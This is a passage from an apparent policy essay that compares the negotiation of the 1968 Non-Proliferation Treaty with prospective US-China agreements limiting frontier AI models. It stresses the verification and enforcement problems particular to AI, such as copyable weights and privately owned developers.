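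The draft then went to the other governments. When President Johnson announced it, he said that all governments could consider it and that the conference would negotiate it (Johnson, 1967, *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*). Many members wanted changes. Mexico asked the nuclear powers to turn their stated intention to negotiate disarmament into a duty. Sweden wanted inspections to extend gradually to the nuclear powers' own civilian facilities. India insisted that the treaty also stop the existing nuclear powers from making more weapons.

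The order in which the two powers used the venues also mattered. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, from August 1967, reports that the American negotiator, William Foster, wanted the committee to recommend the treaty before it went to the General Assembly. He evidently thought that support from the smaller group would help win support in the larger one.

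The two powers presented a revised draft in January 1968, and the General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). Countries began signing it less than a year after the identical drafts appeared. Article VI included a version of the duty to negotiate disarmament that Mexico had sought, but the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept inspections. The wider process gave other countries some influence, though far from an equal say, over a bargain they had not started.

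Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because it disrupted their alliances, so they colluded to coerce some of the states that resisted. They could do this only because most other states complied voluntarily as part of a larger bargain. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security studies, Nuti puts more weight on Soviet worries about West Germany and on the growing parity between the two arsenals.

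On either account, the two governments shared an interest before they chose a venue, which fits the view that the split is a symptom. But the UN process still mattered, because they could not have bound the rest of the world by themselves. Even a successful bargain may not last. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the system that superpower cooperation once supported.

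### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons while asking most other countries not to build any. A limit on frontier models, by contrast, would first restrict American and Chinese developers. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would be a closer parallel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would work on one, according to GCSP. Even such an agreement could restrict Chinese companies, because they publish the weights of some of their best models.

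A limit on the United States and China themselves would be more like the later treaties on the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) distinguishes from non-proliferation treaties and test bans. The two superpowers found it much harder to accept checks on themselves. In the same committee in 1967, the Soviet Union rejected all on-site inspections for a ban on underground nuclear tests, while the United States insisted on some. They did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until the INF Treaty of 1987.

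Verification would be harder still for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) lists facility inspections among the main powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for uranium and plutonium at known sites. A model's weights are a computer file, which someone can copy without leaving a gap in any inventory. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, but a cap on computing power would miss a smaller model improved through distillation.

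Inspectors would also have to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers, which might require access that exposed trade secrets or military work. The analysis in War on the Rocks therefore examines what else an inspection would reveal and whether it would detect a violation soon enough to be useful. Nuclear treaties offer ways to think about these problems, but inspectors cannot simply apply the same procedures to AI.

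The other main difference is that private companies build the leading AI models, whereas in 1967 each government controlled the weapons it was negotiating about. Trump's June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models expressly rejects mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note, so American developers can decline to take part.

Even binding rules may not have the effect a government wants. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that American administrations of both parties used tariffs and export controls to draw companies out of China, and that most companies found ways around them. The United States and the Soviet Union could carry out much of their nuclear bargain by giving orders to their own officials. To enforce a limit on frontier models, Washington and Beijing would also need domestic laws that bind their developers and ways to catch those that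 move the work elsewhere.
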